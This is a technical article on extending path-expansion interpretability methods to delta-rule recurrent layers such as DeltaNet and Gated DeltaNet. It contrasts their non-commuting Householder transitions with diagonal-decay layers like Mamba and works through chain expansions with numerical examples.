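# Path expansion in delta-rule recurrent networks, whose state transitions do not commute

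## Linear recurrences, the delta rule and path expansion

Delta-rule recurrent networks are sequence models whose memory is a matrix of fixed size. At each token, the network reads what the matrix holds under that token's key, compares it with the value the token supplies, and writes back a correction. DeltaNet, the first of these networks under its present name, dates from 2021. In some large language models, most layers are now descended from it.

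Path expansion is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a neural network's weights and activations to work out what it computes. It rewrites a network's output as a sum of terms, one for each route from an input token to the output, so that researchers can study each route separately. It was devised for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Delta-rule networks are harder to analyze this way because each step of their recurrence multiplies the memory by a matrix, and these matrices do not commute, which means that applying them in a different order generally gives a different result.

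### Linear attention as a recurrence

A transformer represents each token of a text as a vector x_t. An attention layer multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a query q_t = W_Q x_t, a key k_t = W_K x_t and a value v_t = W_V x_t. The layer's output at token t is a weighted average of the values so far, where the weight of token i's value is proportional to the exponential of k_i^T q_t. The softmax function normalizes the weights so that they add up to one. The layer compares every query with every earlier key, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence length, and the number of keys and values it must store grows with every token.

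Linear attention removes the exponential. In the simplest version, the one from which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, start, the normalizing denominator goes too, because it can make the numbers unstable. What remains can be regrouped:

o_t = Σ_(i≤t) v_i (k_i^T q_t) = (Σ_(i≤t) v_i k_i^T) q_t

The sum in the right-hand bracket does not involve the query, so the layer can keep it as a running total. This total is the state S_t, a matrix with one row per value dimension and one column per key dimension:

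S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T,  o_t = S_t q_t

Written this way, the layer is a recurrent network. It costs the same amount of work per token however long the text has become.

The construction predates transformers. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that, apart from normalization, it is equivalent to a design from the early 1990s. In that design, a "slow" network with ordinary trained weights learns to program the "fast" weights of a second network as the input arrives. The state S_t is the fast weight matrix, and each outer product v_t k_t^T is one programming instruction.

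The same work derives the main weakness of this memory, which is interference between keys that are not orthogonal. If a layer has stored two pairs, (k_1, v_1) and (k_2, v_2), with keys of length one, a query equal to k_1 returns v_1 + (k_2^T k_1) v_2. The second term vanishes if the keys are orthogonal, but at an angle of 60 degrees it adds half of v_2 to the correct answer. A space of d dimensions contains at most d mutually orthogonal keys, so once the layer has stored more than d associations, some of them must interfere. Interference is plainest when a key is repeated. If a text assigns a new value to a key already in use, additive memory returns the sum of the old and new values, because the update cannot remove the old one.

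A common remedy is to multiply the old state by a decay factor, or by one factor per channel, before each write, as the recurrent layers Mamba-2 and Gated Linear Attention do. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) object in *Gated Delta Networks* that uniform decay forgets everything at the same rate, so the layer can't remove one outdated association without weakening all the others.

### The delta rule

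DeltaNet removes only what stands in the way. Schlag and colleagues proposed an update in three steps, which for keys of length one looks like this:

v_old = S_(t-1) k_t

v_new = β_t v_t + (1 - β_t) v_old

S_t = S_(t-1) - v_old k_t^T + v_new k_t^T

The layer reads the value stored under the current key k_t, blends it with the incoming value to get v_new, then subtracts the old value and writes v_new in its place. The layer computes the scalar write strength β_t from the token. After the update, a query equal to k_t returns exactly v_new.

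In the example with two keys at 60 degrees, additive memory answers a query for k_2 with v_2 + 0.5 v_1, while the delta rule at full write strength answers with v_2 alone. But the second write degrades the older association, so a query for k_1 now returns 0.75 v_1 + 0.5 v_2. The rule therefore ensures exact recall of the latest write but does not eliminate interference, as expected, since the number of dimensions has not changed.

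There are two ways of reading the update, and both are useful later. The first comes from optimization. Put v_old and v_new into the third line and it becomes

S_t = S_(t-1) - β_t (S_(t-1) k_t - v_t) k_t^T

The expression in brackets is the state's error in predicting v_t from k_t. The squared error L_t(S) = ½ ||S k_t - v_t||² has gradient (S k_t - v_t) k_t^T with respect to S, so the update is one step of gradient descent on that loss, with learning rate β_t. It makes no correction where the prediction is already right. This is the Widrow-Hoff, or least-mean-squares, rule, known in engineering since 1960. Additive linear attention also takes a gradient step, but on the loss -⟨S k_t, v_t⟩, whose gradient is the same whether or not the state already predicts v_t correctly. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuitive reason why additive linear attention is worse at retrieving facts from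 its context.

The second reading is algebraic, and it is the one that matters for path expansion. Collect the terms that contain the old state:

S_t = S_(t-1) (I - β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T

The update multiplies the old state from the right by I - β_t k_t k_t^T, called the transition matrix, and then adds the new content. A matrix of this form, the identity minus a multiple of k k^T, is called a generalized Householder matrix, after the reflections that numerical analysts use to factor matrices.

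Its geometry is simple. Each row of the state is a vector in the space of keys, and the transition matrix treats all rows alike. Split a row into a part that points along k_t and a part at right angles to it. The second part passes through unchanged, whatever β_t is. The first part shrinks or flips by the factor 1 - β_t:

- At β = 0 the factor is 1 and the matrix is the identity. The write term contains β as well, so the token leaves no trace in the state.
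- At β = 1 the factor is 0. The matrix projects each row onto the hyperplane at right angles to the key, which erases what the state held in that one direction and keeps the other d - 1. Nothing can recover the erased part from the state afterwards.
- At β = 2 the factor is -1. The matrix reflects each row in the same hyperplane, so lengths stay as they were and a second reflection with the same key would undo the first. The value stored under the key becomes 2v_t - v_old, an overshoot beyond the target.

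The original DeltaNet passes β_t through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1, so its transition matrix cannot be a reflection. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh note that letting β_t range up to 2 allows the matrix to have a negative eigenvalue and helps with state tracking, the task of following a system through updates whose order matters.

The length of the keys matters too. The factor along the key is 1 - β_t only for a key of length one, and for a long enough key its size would exceed 1, so that repeated updates could blow the state up. Schlag and colleagues divided each key by the sum of its components. Yang and colleagues divided by its Euclidean length instead, which gives the clean projection at β = 1, and in a 340-million-parameter model this change alone brought perplexity on the Wikitext benchmark down from 31.12 to 28.03. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text,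 so lower is better.)

For three years the delta rule was used only at small scale, because the original training procedure processed sequences one token at a time and left graphics processors mostly idle. Yang and colleagues solved this by using the Householder form of the transition matrices. Products of matrices of this form can be stored compactly in the WY representation, a long-established method in numerical analysis, and this allowed them to process a sequence in chunks. They trained a DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. It reached a Wikitext perplexity of 16.87, compared with 17.06 for Mamba, a recurrent model with input-dependent decay, 17.22 for Gated Linear Attention and 16.85 for a standard transformer. On tasks that require retrieving facts from a document, DeltaNet at this size mostly did worse than Gated Linear Attention, which had a state twice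 as large.

Later versions add gates. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the transition matrix by a decay α_t between 0 and 1, so that the layer can also clear its whole memory quickly when the subject changes:

S_t = α_t S_(t-1) (I - β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T

Tests on 1.3-billion-parameter models support combining decay with the delta rule. In each test, the model had to find one item in a long text. When the item was a pass-key in a text of 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet found it 98.8% of the time, Gated DeltaNet, which uses both mechanisms, 91.8%, and Mamba-2, which uses only decay, 30.4%. When the item was a number in a text of 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet found it 92.2% of the time, Mamba-2 56.2% and DeltaNet 18.6%.

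*Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation for the next two members of the family. Kimi Delta Attention replaces the single decay with one per key channel. Gated DeltaNet-2 splits β_t into an erase gate, which acts on key channels, and a write gate, which acts on value channels. Its transition matrix, after the decay, is I - e_t k_t^T, where e_t is the key with each entry scaled by the erase gate. This matrix is generally not symmetric, so it is not strictly a Householder matrix, but it still differs from the identity by a single outer product. All four layers pose the same difficulty for path expansion.

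### Path expansion

Path expansion comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic. They studied transformers with at most two layers, removed the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that normally sit between attention layers, and left biases and layer normalization out of the analysis. Omitting the MLPs is the serious simplification, and Elhage and colleagues call it a major weakness of their work.

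Their starting point is the residual stream. Each layer of a transformer reads from a running vector at every token position and adds its result back to it, so at any depth this vector is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own contribution. For one head, let A be the table of attention weights, with A_(t,i) the weight that token t gives to token i. The head's output at token t is then

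Σ_i A_(t,i) W_O W_V x_i

where W_O is the matrix that carries the result back into the residual stream. Four learned matrices appear in a head, but they only ever act in pairs. The output-value matrix W_OV = W_O W_V determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. The query-key matrix W_QK = W_Q^T W_K determines where it attends, since the score between two tokens is x_t^T W_QK x_i.

Attention weights depend on the input, so the network as a whole is not linear. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by a thought experiment. Run the model once and record the attention weights of every head. Then run it again with those weights held fixed at the recorded values. In the second run the output is a linear function of the tokens, and one can multiply it out like any product of sums. Write W_E for the matrix that embeds tokens and W_U for the one that turns the residual stream into scores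 for the next token, and let A ⊗ W stand for the operation that mixes positions according to A and applies W to the vector at each position. A one-layer model is then

(Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) (Id ⊗ W_E) = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The equation expands a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path. The first term is the direct path from a token to the prediction of the next token, which can only express statistics of adjacent tokens, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term goes through exactly one head, which moves information from an earlier token to the current one and so changes the odds of the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram.

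The matrices in the sum relate tokens to tokens, so a person can look up entries in them. By one summary statistic, the eigenvalues of W_U W_OV^h W_E, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copy tokens. The expansion also exposed errors that are hard to understand without looking inside the model. For example, a single head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because separate matrices determine the source token and its effect on the output. The expanded matrices are still large, with about 2.5 billion entries each for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

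A second layer adds a second factor to the product, which produces terms that pass through two heads in sequence. Such a term has the attention table A^(h2) A^(h1) and the weight matrix W_U W_OV^(h2) W_OV^(h1) W_E, so it behaves like a head and is called a "virtual attention head". With 12 heads per layer, the sum has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms. First-layer heads also affect the second layer's queries and keys, and in these small models this effect mattered more than the virtual heads. Holding the attention weights fixed hides this effect, so Elhage and colleagues expand the attention scores separately.

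Path expansion works because each term separates how strongly token i reaches token t, measured by the number A_(t,i), from what token i contributes, determined by a fixed product of weight matrices. Additive linear attention keeps this separation and uses a simpler attention weight, k_i^T q_t, which depends only on tokens i and t. A softmax weight also depends on other tokens through the shared denominator.

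### Why the question has become practical

For some years, interpretability researchers could ignore delta-rule layers because hardly any models in use contained them. Hybrid models, which alternate recurrent layers with ordinary attention, have changed that. Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, describes the 40 layers of its Qwen3.5-35B-A3B model (February 2026) as ten repetitions of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. The largest version for which Qwen has published such figures, with 397 billion parameters, repeats this pattern 15 times, so 45 of its 60 layers use the delta rule. *dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for the small versions, from 18 of 24 layers in the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 24 of 32 in the 9-billion-parameter model, and describes a wider move towards such hybrids.

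Key collisions are also a problem at this scale. In the 35-billion-parameter model, a Gated DeltaNet head has 128 dimensions, and the model accepts 262,144 tokens without special extension. A full context therefore holds 2,048 tokens for every orthogonal key that fits in a head, so the head must be correcting old associations constantly. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), which introduces a successor, reports that in a hybrid model of 31.6 billion parameters the new layer had a higher average score than both Kimi Delta Attention and Mamba-2 in every test category.

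TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, now includes an adapter for Qwen3.5. The adapter gives access to a layer's internal quantities but does not provide a method for interpreting them.

*On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes a typical DeltaNet layer. Queries, keys and values each pass through a short convolution, which mixes in neighbouring tokens, and through a nonlinear function, SiLU. The layer then scales queries and keys to length one, runs the recurrence, normalizes the result and projects it back into the residual stream. As the counterpart of holding attention weights fixed, we can hold the keys, queries, write strengths and gates fixed as computed on a given input. The output of the recurrence is then a linear function of the values v_1, …, v_t. It is not linear in the residual stream, because the layer applies SiLU to the values before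 the recurrence.

Inside the recurrence, frozen keys seem to leave nothing to worry about. Each new state is the old state times a known matrix, plus a known multiple of v_t k_t^T. Path expansion needed only linearity to get started, and here it is. The trouble lies in the known matrix. Between the moment when token i writes its value and the moment when token t reads the state, every token in between has multiplied the state by its own transition matrix. In additive linear attention these matrices are all the identity, and with diagonal decays they only rescale each channel. Householder matrices mix the channels. For two of them, M_1 = I - β_1 k_1 k_1^T and M_2 = I - β_2 k_2 k_2^T, the order makes a difference of

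M_1 M_2 - M_2 M_1 = β_1 β_2 (k_1^T k_2) (k_1 k_2^T - k_2 k_1^T)

which is zero only if the keys are orthogonal or parallel, or if one of the write strengths is zero. As *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) points out, a line of research exploits exactly this failure to commute in order to solve state-tracking tasks.

The two-key example already shows the difficulty of path expansion in DeltaNet. A query for k_1 returned v_1 with a weight of 0.75 instead of 1, and the missing quarter is the square of k_1^T k_2. This weight is for the path from token 1 to the query, but it depends on the key of token 2, which the path does not visit. With a thousand tokens in between, the weight may depend on a thousand keys and their order. Yang and colleagues mention in passing that DeltaNet's table of attention weights might interest interpretability researchers. The table exists because the layer is linear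 in its state, but it is hard to expand into paths that a person can read.

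## How diagonal decays keep one weight per path

The natural comparison for DeltaNet is a recurrence with a diagonal transition matrix. Such a layer can forget, yet its output still splits into one weight per pair of tokens. Each step multiplies every key channel c, meaning every column of the state, by a decay α_(t,c) between 0 and 1, and then adds the new content:

S_t = S_(t-1) diag(α_t) + v_t k_t^T

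According to *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention* (2025), Mamba-2 uses the same decay for all channels of a head, while Gated Linear Attention and HGRN2, a related recurrent network, compute a separate decay for each channel.

### Unrolling the recurrence

If the state starts empty, the first three steps give

S_1 = v_1 k_1^T

S_2 = v_1 k_1^T diag(α_2) + v_2 k_2^T

S_3 = v_1 k_1^T diag(α_2) diag(α_3) + v_2 k_2^T diag(α_3) + v_3 k_3^T

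Each write picks up the decays of all the tokens that come after it. Multiplying the state by the query gives the output:

o_t = Σ_(i≤t) a_(t,i) v_i,  a_(t,i) = Σ_c q_(t,c) k_(i,c) Π_(j=i+1…t) α_(j,c)

The scalar a_(t,i) is the effective attention weight, and it replaces the transformer's A_(t,i). If the values are a plain projection of the residual stream, token i contributes a_(t,i) W_O W_V x_i to the output at token t.

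In this formula, coordinate c of the key combines only with coordinate c of the query, so each channel contributes exactly one term per pair of tokens. A head with 128 channels has 128 terms per pair, whether the tokens are adjacent or 10,000 positions apart.

Within a channel the decays are ordinary numbers. They multiply in any order, and their logarithms add. Write Λ_(t,c) for the running total log α_(1,c) + … + log α_(t,c). The product of the decays between i and t is then exp(Λ_(t,c) - Λ_(i,c)), and as long as no decay is exactly zero, the weight becomes

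a_(t,i) = Σ_c [q_(t,c) exp(Λ_(t,c))] [k_(i,c) exp(-Λ_(i,c))]

This is again a dot product of a query and a key, each rescaled by the decay accumulated up to its position. The tokens between the two affect the product only through one number per channel, and their keys do not appear in it.

With a single decay per head, the product of decays no longer depends on the channel c, so it moves outside the sum. The weight is then k_i^T q_t, as in additive linear attention, times the product of the decays between steps i and t. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, describes this as attention with a mask whose entries are those products. A single decay can weaken a path but not change its sign, whereas per-channel decays can change the sign because a positive term in one channel may fade faster than a negative term in another.

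A small example has two channels and three tokens. Let the keys be k_1 = (0.6, 0.8), k_2 = (0.8, 0.6) and k_3 = (0, 1), the query q_3 = (1, 0.5), and the decays α_2 = (0.5, 0.9) and α_3 = (0.8, 0.5). Between token 1 and the query, the first channel keeps 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of its content and the second keeps 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The weight of token 1 is therefore

a_(3,1) = 1 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42

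Without decay it would be 1. The same calculation gives 0.79 for token 2 and 0.5 for token 3, so the output is 0.42 v_1 + 0.79 v_2 + 0.5 v_3.

Swapping the two decays gives α_2 = (0.8, 0.5) and α_3 = (0.5, 0.9). The channels still keep 0.4 and 0.45, so token 1 still has a weight of 0.42. The weight of token 2 changes to 0.67, only because a different decay now follows its write. Replacing k_2 with any other key would not affect a_(3,1), which is not true under the delta rule.

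Trained decays can make the sum much shorter. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) examines single-layer models trained to copy sequences. In Gated Linear Attention with one decay per channel, 30.7% of key channels had a half-life of less than one token. These channels retain less than a thousandth of a write after ten tokens, so we can drop them from the sum for distant pairs. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because copying with a single layer has unusual memory requirements.

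### Implicit attention matrices

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) were the first to use the unrolled form for interpretability, in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*. They studied the original Mamba, where C acts as the query, B as the key and x as the value. In *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) write Mamba's decay as a separate gate for each entry of the state, whereas a diagonal transition matrix has only one per column. The unrolling works as before, but each value channel has its own weight for the same pair of tokens.

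A small vision transformer has 3 attention heads per layer, while the Mamba model of the corresponding size has 384 channels, and each channel's table is a sum over N state coordinates. Ali and colleagues estimate that Mamba has about 100N times as many attention matrices as a transformer. That is too many to inspect individually, so they averaged over the channels and fed the result into attribution methods built for transformers.

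Their main test used image classifiers, which take patches of a picture as tokens. An attribution method ranks the pixels by relevance, and the experimenter masks them starting from either end of the ranking. If the ranking is right, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are masked first and slowly when the least relevant are masked first. Each score is the area under the accuracy curve between 10% and 90% of pixels masked. By this measure, the Mamba tables were about as useful as a transformer's when the most relevant pixels were masked first, and clearly less useful in the opposite order. Ali and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank architectures, since the Mamba model may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches.

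Their matrices covered the recurrence and nothing else. A Mamba layer also contains a short convolution and a SiLU function before the recurrence, and an output gate after it. Later the same year, the same three researchers included these parts. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write the layer, for each channel, as one matrix acting on the sequence:

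H = W' α̂ Z M

From right to left, M is the convolution, written as a matrix of shifted filter weights. Z is a diagonal matrix of sigmoid values that applies SiLU, since SiLU(x) equals x times the sigmoid of x. The matrix α̂ holds the effective attention weights, and W' is a diagonal matrix of output gate values. Mamba-2 needs another diagonal matrix for the scaling factors of its normalization. Similar products describe other recurrent architectures, including Griffin, RWKV, RetNet and HGRN, although the derivation for RWKV omits one step that mixes neighbouring values.

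The fuller matrix gave better explanations of the same model, as these scores on the ImageNet validation set show:

| Attribution method | Masking order | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, whole layer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Most relevant first (lower is better) | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| Raw attention | Least relevant first (higher is better) | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| Attention rollout | Most relevant first | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
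| Attention rollout | Least relevant first | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| Attribution with gradients | Most relevant first | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Attribution with gradients | Least relevant first | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |

The fair comparison is between the two Mamba columns, because they describe the same network. In a second test, Wolf and colleagues used the maps to pick out the object in a picture, and removed one component at a time from the matrix. The overlap with the true outline was 62.5% for the full matrix, 62.4% without SiLU, 55.8% without the gate and 50.6% without the convolution. The recurrence alone reached 53.2%. So components outside the recurrence do a good part of determining which tokens matter, even though only the recurrence carries information over long distances.

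These scores measure whether a map ranks patches usefully. They don't test whether H reproduces the layer's output, apart from biases, on the input that produced it. That follows from the algebra and needs no experiment. A different input produces a different H.

### Token contributions in LaTIM

A weight measures how strongly a path transmits, but a large weight on a tiny value contributes little. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) computes the vector that each token adds to a layer's output, for both Mamba and Mamba-2. In the simplest version, the score of a pair of tokens is the length of that vector. This also reduces the number of values to examine. A Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers and about a thousand channels, but the vector combines all channels of a layer, so each layer has only one score per pair.

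SiLU prevents the convolution's output from being divided exactly among tokens, because the convolution sums a few neighbouring tokens and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. Pitorro and Treviso approximate the division by applying SiLU to each token's share and adding the results. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the error grew with depth, from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.45 in the second and 0.57 in the last. They then removed the activation function and continued training, which made the layer exactly decomposable and reduced the error to zero. Translation quality fell only slightly, with a COMET score of 83.3 against 83.6 for a model with SiLU and the same extra training. Freezing the sigmoid values, as Wolf and colleagues do, also makes the step additive. It requires no retraining but adds one more quantity to those held fixed.

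Copying gave the clearest test because the correct answer is known. Small models learned to repeat a string of 50 tokens, and a good map should link each copied token to its source or to a token directly beside it. For Mamba-2, LaTIM reached an average precision of 0.86 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for the 2024 matrices, which cover only the recurrence. For the original Mamba, average precision rose only from 0.36 to 0.41, or to 0.47 with a different way of scoring the vectors.

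For German-to-English translation, Pitorro and Treviso compared the maps with human word alignments. With the smaller Mamba model, the error rate was 0.46 for LaTIM and 0.84 for the 2024 matrices. Both figures come from each method's best layer, which a user could not identify without the human alignments. When the methods had to combine all layers into one map, LaTIM's error rate was 0.68, worse than the 0.50 of MambaLRP, an older technique that passes relevance scores backwards through the network. The decomposition therefore works well within a layer, but tracing contributions through several layers is a separate problem.

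The maps also helped to explain a retrieval failure in pretrained Mamba-2 models. These models almost always found a number hidden in a 1,024-token text when it was the only one. With two numbers under different names, the 370-million-parameter model's accuracy dropped to 57.6%. It was 65.4% when the right number came first and 47.3% when it came second. In one example where the model returned the wrong number, LaTIM showed contributions from both numbers, while the older matrices highlighted filler such as "mentioned". This is only one case, but it is consistent with a memory that holds both numbers but separates them poorly.

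LaTIM could in principle extend to DeltaNet, as Pitorro and Treviso suggest, because DeltaNet also has a weight a_(t,i). But LaTIM's formula computes this weight by multiplying decays entry by entry, which does not work for DeltaNet's Householder matrices.

### What stays outside the sum

The convolution is the easiest of the remaining parts to handle because it is linear and affects the paths only by letting a token enter the recurrence at several neighbouring positions. This creates several routes from token i to token t instead of one, and a method that ignores them assigns credit to the wrong neighbour. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026), a method for video classifiers built on Mamba, corrects for this by passing each position's score back along the filter weights.

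Output gates are a bigger problem for the idea of one weight per path, because they multiply each output channel by its own factor, computed from the current token. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) points out that this turns the table of weights into a three-dimensional array with a separate weight for every channel, although the result is still linear in the values. Some layers, including Gated DeltaNet, normalize the output before gating it, so the gate can't be merged into the table. We can freeze the normalization factor as well, but this ignores how each token changes it.

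Even when contributions within a layer add up exactly, they give only an estimate of the effect on the prediction, because later layers transform what earlier ones wrote. Trędowicz and colleagues split the state from which the classifier reads into contributions with an exact sum, then use a first-order approximation to relate them to the class score. In their models, the median layer moved the residual stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first layer by 97%. A gradient taken once, at the end of the network, is unreliable over changes this large, so they average the gradient along the way.

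Freezing hides the most in the decays themselves. They depend on the input through nonlinear functions, a sigmoid in Gated Linear Attention and a softplus followed by an exponential in Mamba. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) lists this input-dependent recurrence, SiLU and the output gate as the three parts of Mamba that cause trouble for methods that propagate relevance backwards. The sum over paths treats every decay as a given number, so it has no term for the effect a token has by making the layer forget. Taking logarithms helps somewhat, because each token adds its own amount to the running total of log decay in every channel, and these amounts can be listed token by token. But the amounts are not linear in the residual stream, and they affect the output only after an exponential.

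In the two-channel example, suppose that a different token 2, with the same key and value, sets its first decay to 1 instead of 0.5. Its own path still has a weight of 0.79, but the weight of token 1 rises from 0.42 to 0.66. Path expansion with diagonal decays is exact only for fixed gates, and this effect of token 2 would appear in the expansion as a change in the path from token 1.

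## How the delta rule turns one path into many signed chains

In DeltaNet, the weight of a write depends on the keys of all later tokens up to the query, unlike in a layer with diagonal decays. Multiplying out the recurrence shows the form of this dependence.

### Multiplying out the recurrence

Write M_j for the transition matrix I - β_j k_j k_j^T of token j. If the state starts empty, the first three steps give

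S_1 = β_1 v_1 k_1^T

S_2 = β_1 v_1 k_1^T M_2 + β_2 v_2 k_2^T

S_3 = β_1 v_1 k_1^T M_2 M_3 + β_2 v_2 k_2^T M_3 + β_3 v_3 k_3^T

Yang and colleagues unroll DeltaNet in this way on the way to their training algorithm. Multiplying the state by the query gives an output of the familiar form, a weighted sum of values, with the effective attention weight

a_(t,i) = β_i k_i^T M_(i+1) M_(i+2) … M_t q_t

The matrices stand in the order of the text, with the earliest on the left. (Many papers store the state as keys by values instead. This transposes every formula and puts the latest matrix first.)

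We can't multiply the matrices in the middle channel by channel, but each is the identity minus one outer product, and this lets us multiply out the brackets. At each token after i, choose either the identity or the part -β_j k_j k_j^T. With only two such tokens, j and then l, there are four combinations:

a_(t,i) = β_i [ k_i^T q_t - β_j (k_i^T k_j)(k_j^T q_t) - β_l (k_i^T k_l)(k_l^T q_t) + β_j β_l (k_i^T k_j)(k_j^T k_l)(k_l^T q_t) ]

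In general, suppose that we choose the outer product at m tokens j_1 < j_2 < … < j_m and the identity everywhere else. The resulting term is

(-1)^m β_i β_(j_1) … β_(j_m) (k_i^T k_(j_1)) (k_(j_1)^T k_(j_2)) … (k_(j_m)^T q_t)

Such a term is a chain that starts with the write at token i, passes through the keys of m later tokens and ends at the query. Each bracket is a link, the overlap between two neighbouring keys in the chain or between the last key and the query. Token t can be one of the m tokens, because the layer updates the state before reading it. A chain is zero if any of its links is zero. If all the overlaps are positive, the chain's sign is (-1)^m, and each negative overlap flips it.

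Each link in a chain corresponds to the layer reading its state and correcting what it finds. When token j arrives, the layer reads the state under k_j. The result includes v_i, scaled by k_i^T k_j, because v_i is stored under k_i, which overlaps with k_j. The update removes this part by writing -β_j (k_i^T k_j) v_i under k_j. The state then contains v_i under two keys, with a positive coefficient under k_i and (for a positive overlap) a negative one under k_j. Later tokens read the negative copy like any other content. If a later key k_l overlaps with k_j, the layer reads a negative amount of v_i there and compensates by writing a positive amount under k_l. A chain through m keys therefore consists of m nested corrections, and its sign alternates because each correction subtracts what the layer read.

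In the earlier example with two keys at 60 degrees, the weight of 0.75 is the sum of two chains. The direct chain contributes 1, and the chain through k_2 contributes -0.5 × 0.5 = -0.25.

All chains from token i carry the same vector, v_i, and differ only in its scalar coefficient. The expansion therefore splits up how strongly the token contributes without changing what it contributes. Because the chains share v_i, their coefficients add up to a single number for each pair of tokens, which can be computed without listing the chains.

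### Three tokens and four chains

Take three tokens with full write strength, β = 1, and keys k_1 = (1, 0), k_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and k_3 = (0, 1). The query after the third token is (0, 1). The first key is at right angles to the query, so additive linear attention would give v_1 a weight of zero. The delta rule has four chains from token 1 to the query. The last column shows what happens to them when tokens 2 and 3 swap keys:

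| Keys between the write and the query | Original order | Keys of tokens 2 and 3 swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) only | -(0.6 × 0.8) = -0.48 | -(0.6 × 0.8) = -0.48 |
| (0, 1) only | -(0 × 1) = 0 | -(0 × 1) = 0 |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.48 | 0 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Sum, a_(3,1) | 0 | -0.48 |

In the original order, the correction at token 2 leaves a negative copy of v_1 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the query. Token 3 then overwrites everything stored under (0, 1), including the part of the negative copy that points in this direction. When the write strength is 1, a query equal to the latest key returns exactly the latest value, so the weights of tokens 1 and 2 are both zero and the output is v_3.

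After the swap, the overwrite comes first and removes none of v_1. The token with the key (0.6, 0.8) then makes its correction, and no later token overwrites the result. The output is -0.48 v_1 + 0.36 v_2 + 0.8 v_3, so v_1 has a negative weight even though its key is orthogonal to the query.

Lower write strengths weaken long chains more than short ones because each link to another key multiplies the chain by another β. With all three write strengths at 0.5, the two nonzero chains in the original order are -0.12 and 0.06, so they no longer cancel and the weight is -0.06.

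### Counting chains and counting coordinates

There are t - i transition matrices between token i and the query, and a chain can pass through each in two ways, so there are 2^(t-i) chains. That makes 1,024 chains ten tokens after the write, more than a million after 20, and a 302-digit number after 1,000. The diagonal head with 128 channels has 128 terms at every distance.

One could instead expand the product by following individual coordinates of the state, as the diagonal case suggests. Each entry of a product of m dense d-by-d matrices is a sum over all routes through the m - 1 intermediate coordinates, which gives d^(m-1) terms. For three matrices and 128 dimensions, that is 16,384 terms per entry. The weight a_(t,i) also sums over the coordinates of the first key and the query, so it has 128^4 terms, or about 268 million, compared with eight chains. Diagonal matrices avoid this growth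 because every route that changes coordinates contributes zero. The number of paths therefore depends on how one splits the matrices as well as on the layer.

Chains are also better defined than coordinate routes. If we apply the same rotation to all keys and queries of a DeltaNet head, the individual coordinate terms change, but the output of the recurrence stays the same. The chains also stay the same, because they consist only of dot products and write strengths.

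There are far fewer distinct links than chains. For a write followed by ten more tokens, 55 overlaps between pairs of keys and 11 overlaps with the query determine all 1,024 chains. For a write followed by 1,000 tokens, about half a million overlaps are enough. A researcher can read a table of overlaps for a passage of moderate length, but a list of chains becomes useless after a sentence or two.

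### When long chains matter

Keeping only the short chains works when the keys are nearly orthogonal. There is one direct chain, t - i chains pass through a single key, and each further key multiplies a chain by another small overlap. When the overlaps are larger, this truncation can fail badly, for example when a key repeats.

Suppose token i writes under some key, the next ten tokens have the same key, and the query matches it too, so all overlaps are 1. With full write strength, the correct weight on token i is zero, since the first of the ten tokens replaces the old value. The expansion reaches zero by adding 512 chains worth 1 and 512 chains worth -1. Cutting it off early gives wrong weights. The direct chain alone gives 1, chains with at most one intermediate key give -9, and allowing up to two, three and four gives 36, -84 and 126. The true weight cannot exceed β_i for keys and queries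 of length one, because the transition matrices never lengthen a vector, but partial sums have no such limit.

The case is more favourable when keys are independent and point in uniformly random directions in d dimensions, with the same β for every token. The average of k k^T is then the identity divided by d, so each token between a write and a later read multiplies the write's expected weight by 1 - β/d. On average, DeltaNet would behave like a layer with a single slow decay. With β = 1 and 128 dimensions, a write's expected weight falls to 37% of its initial value after 128 further tokens.

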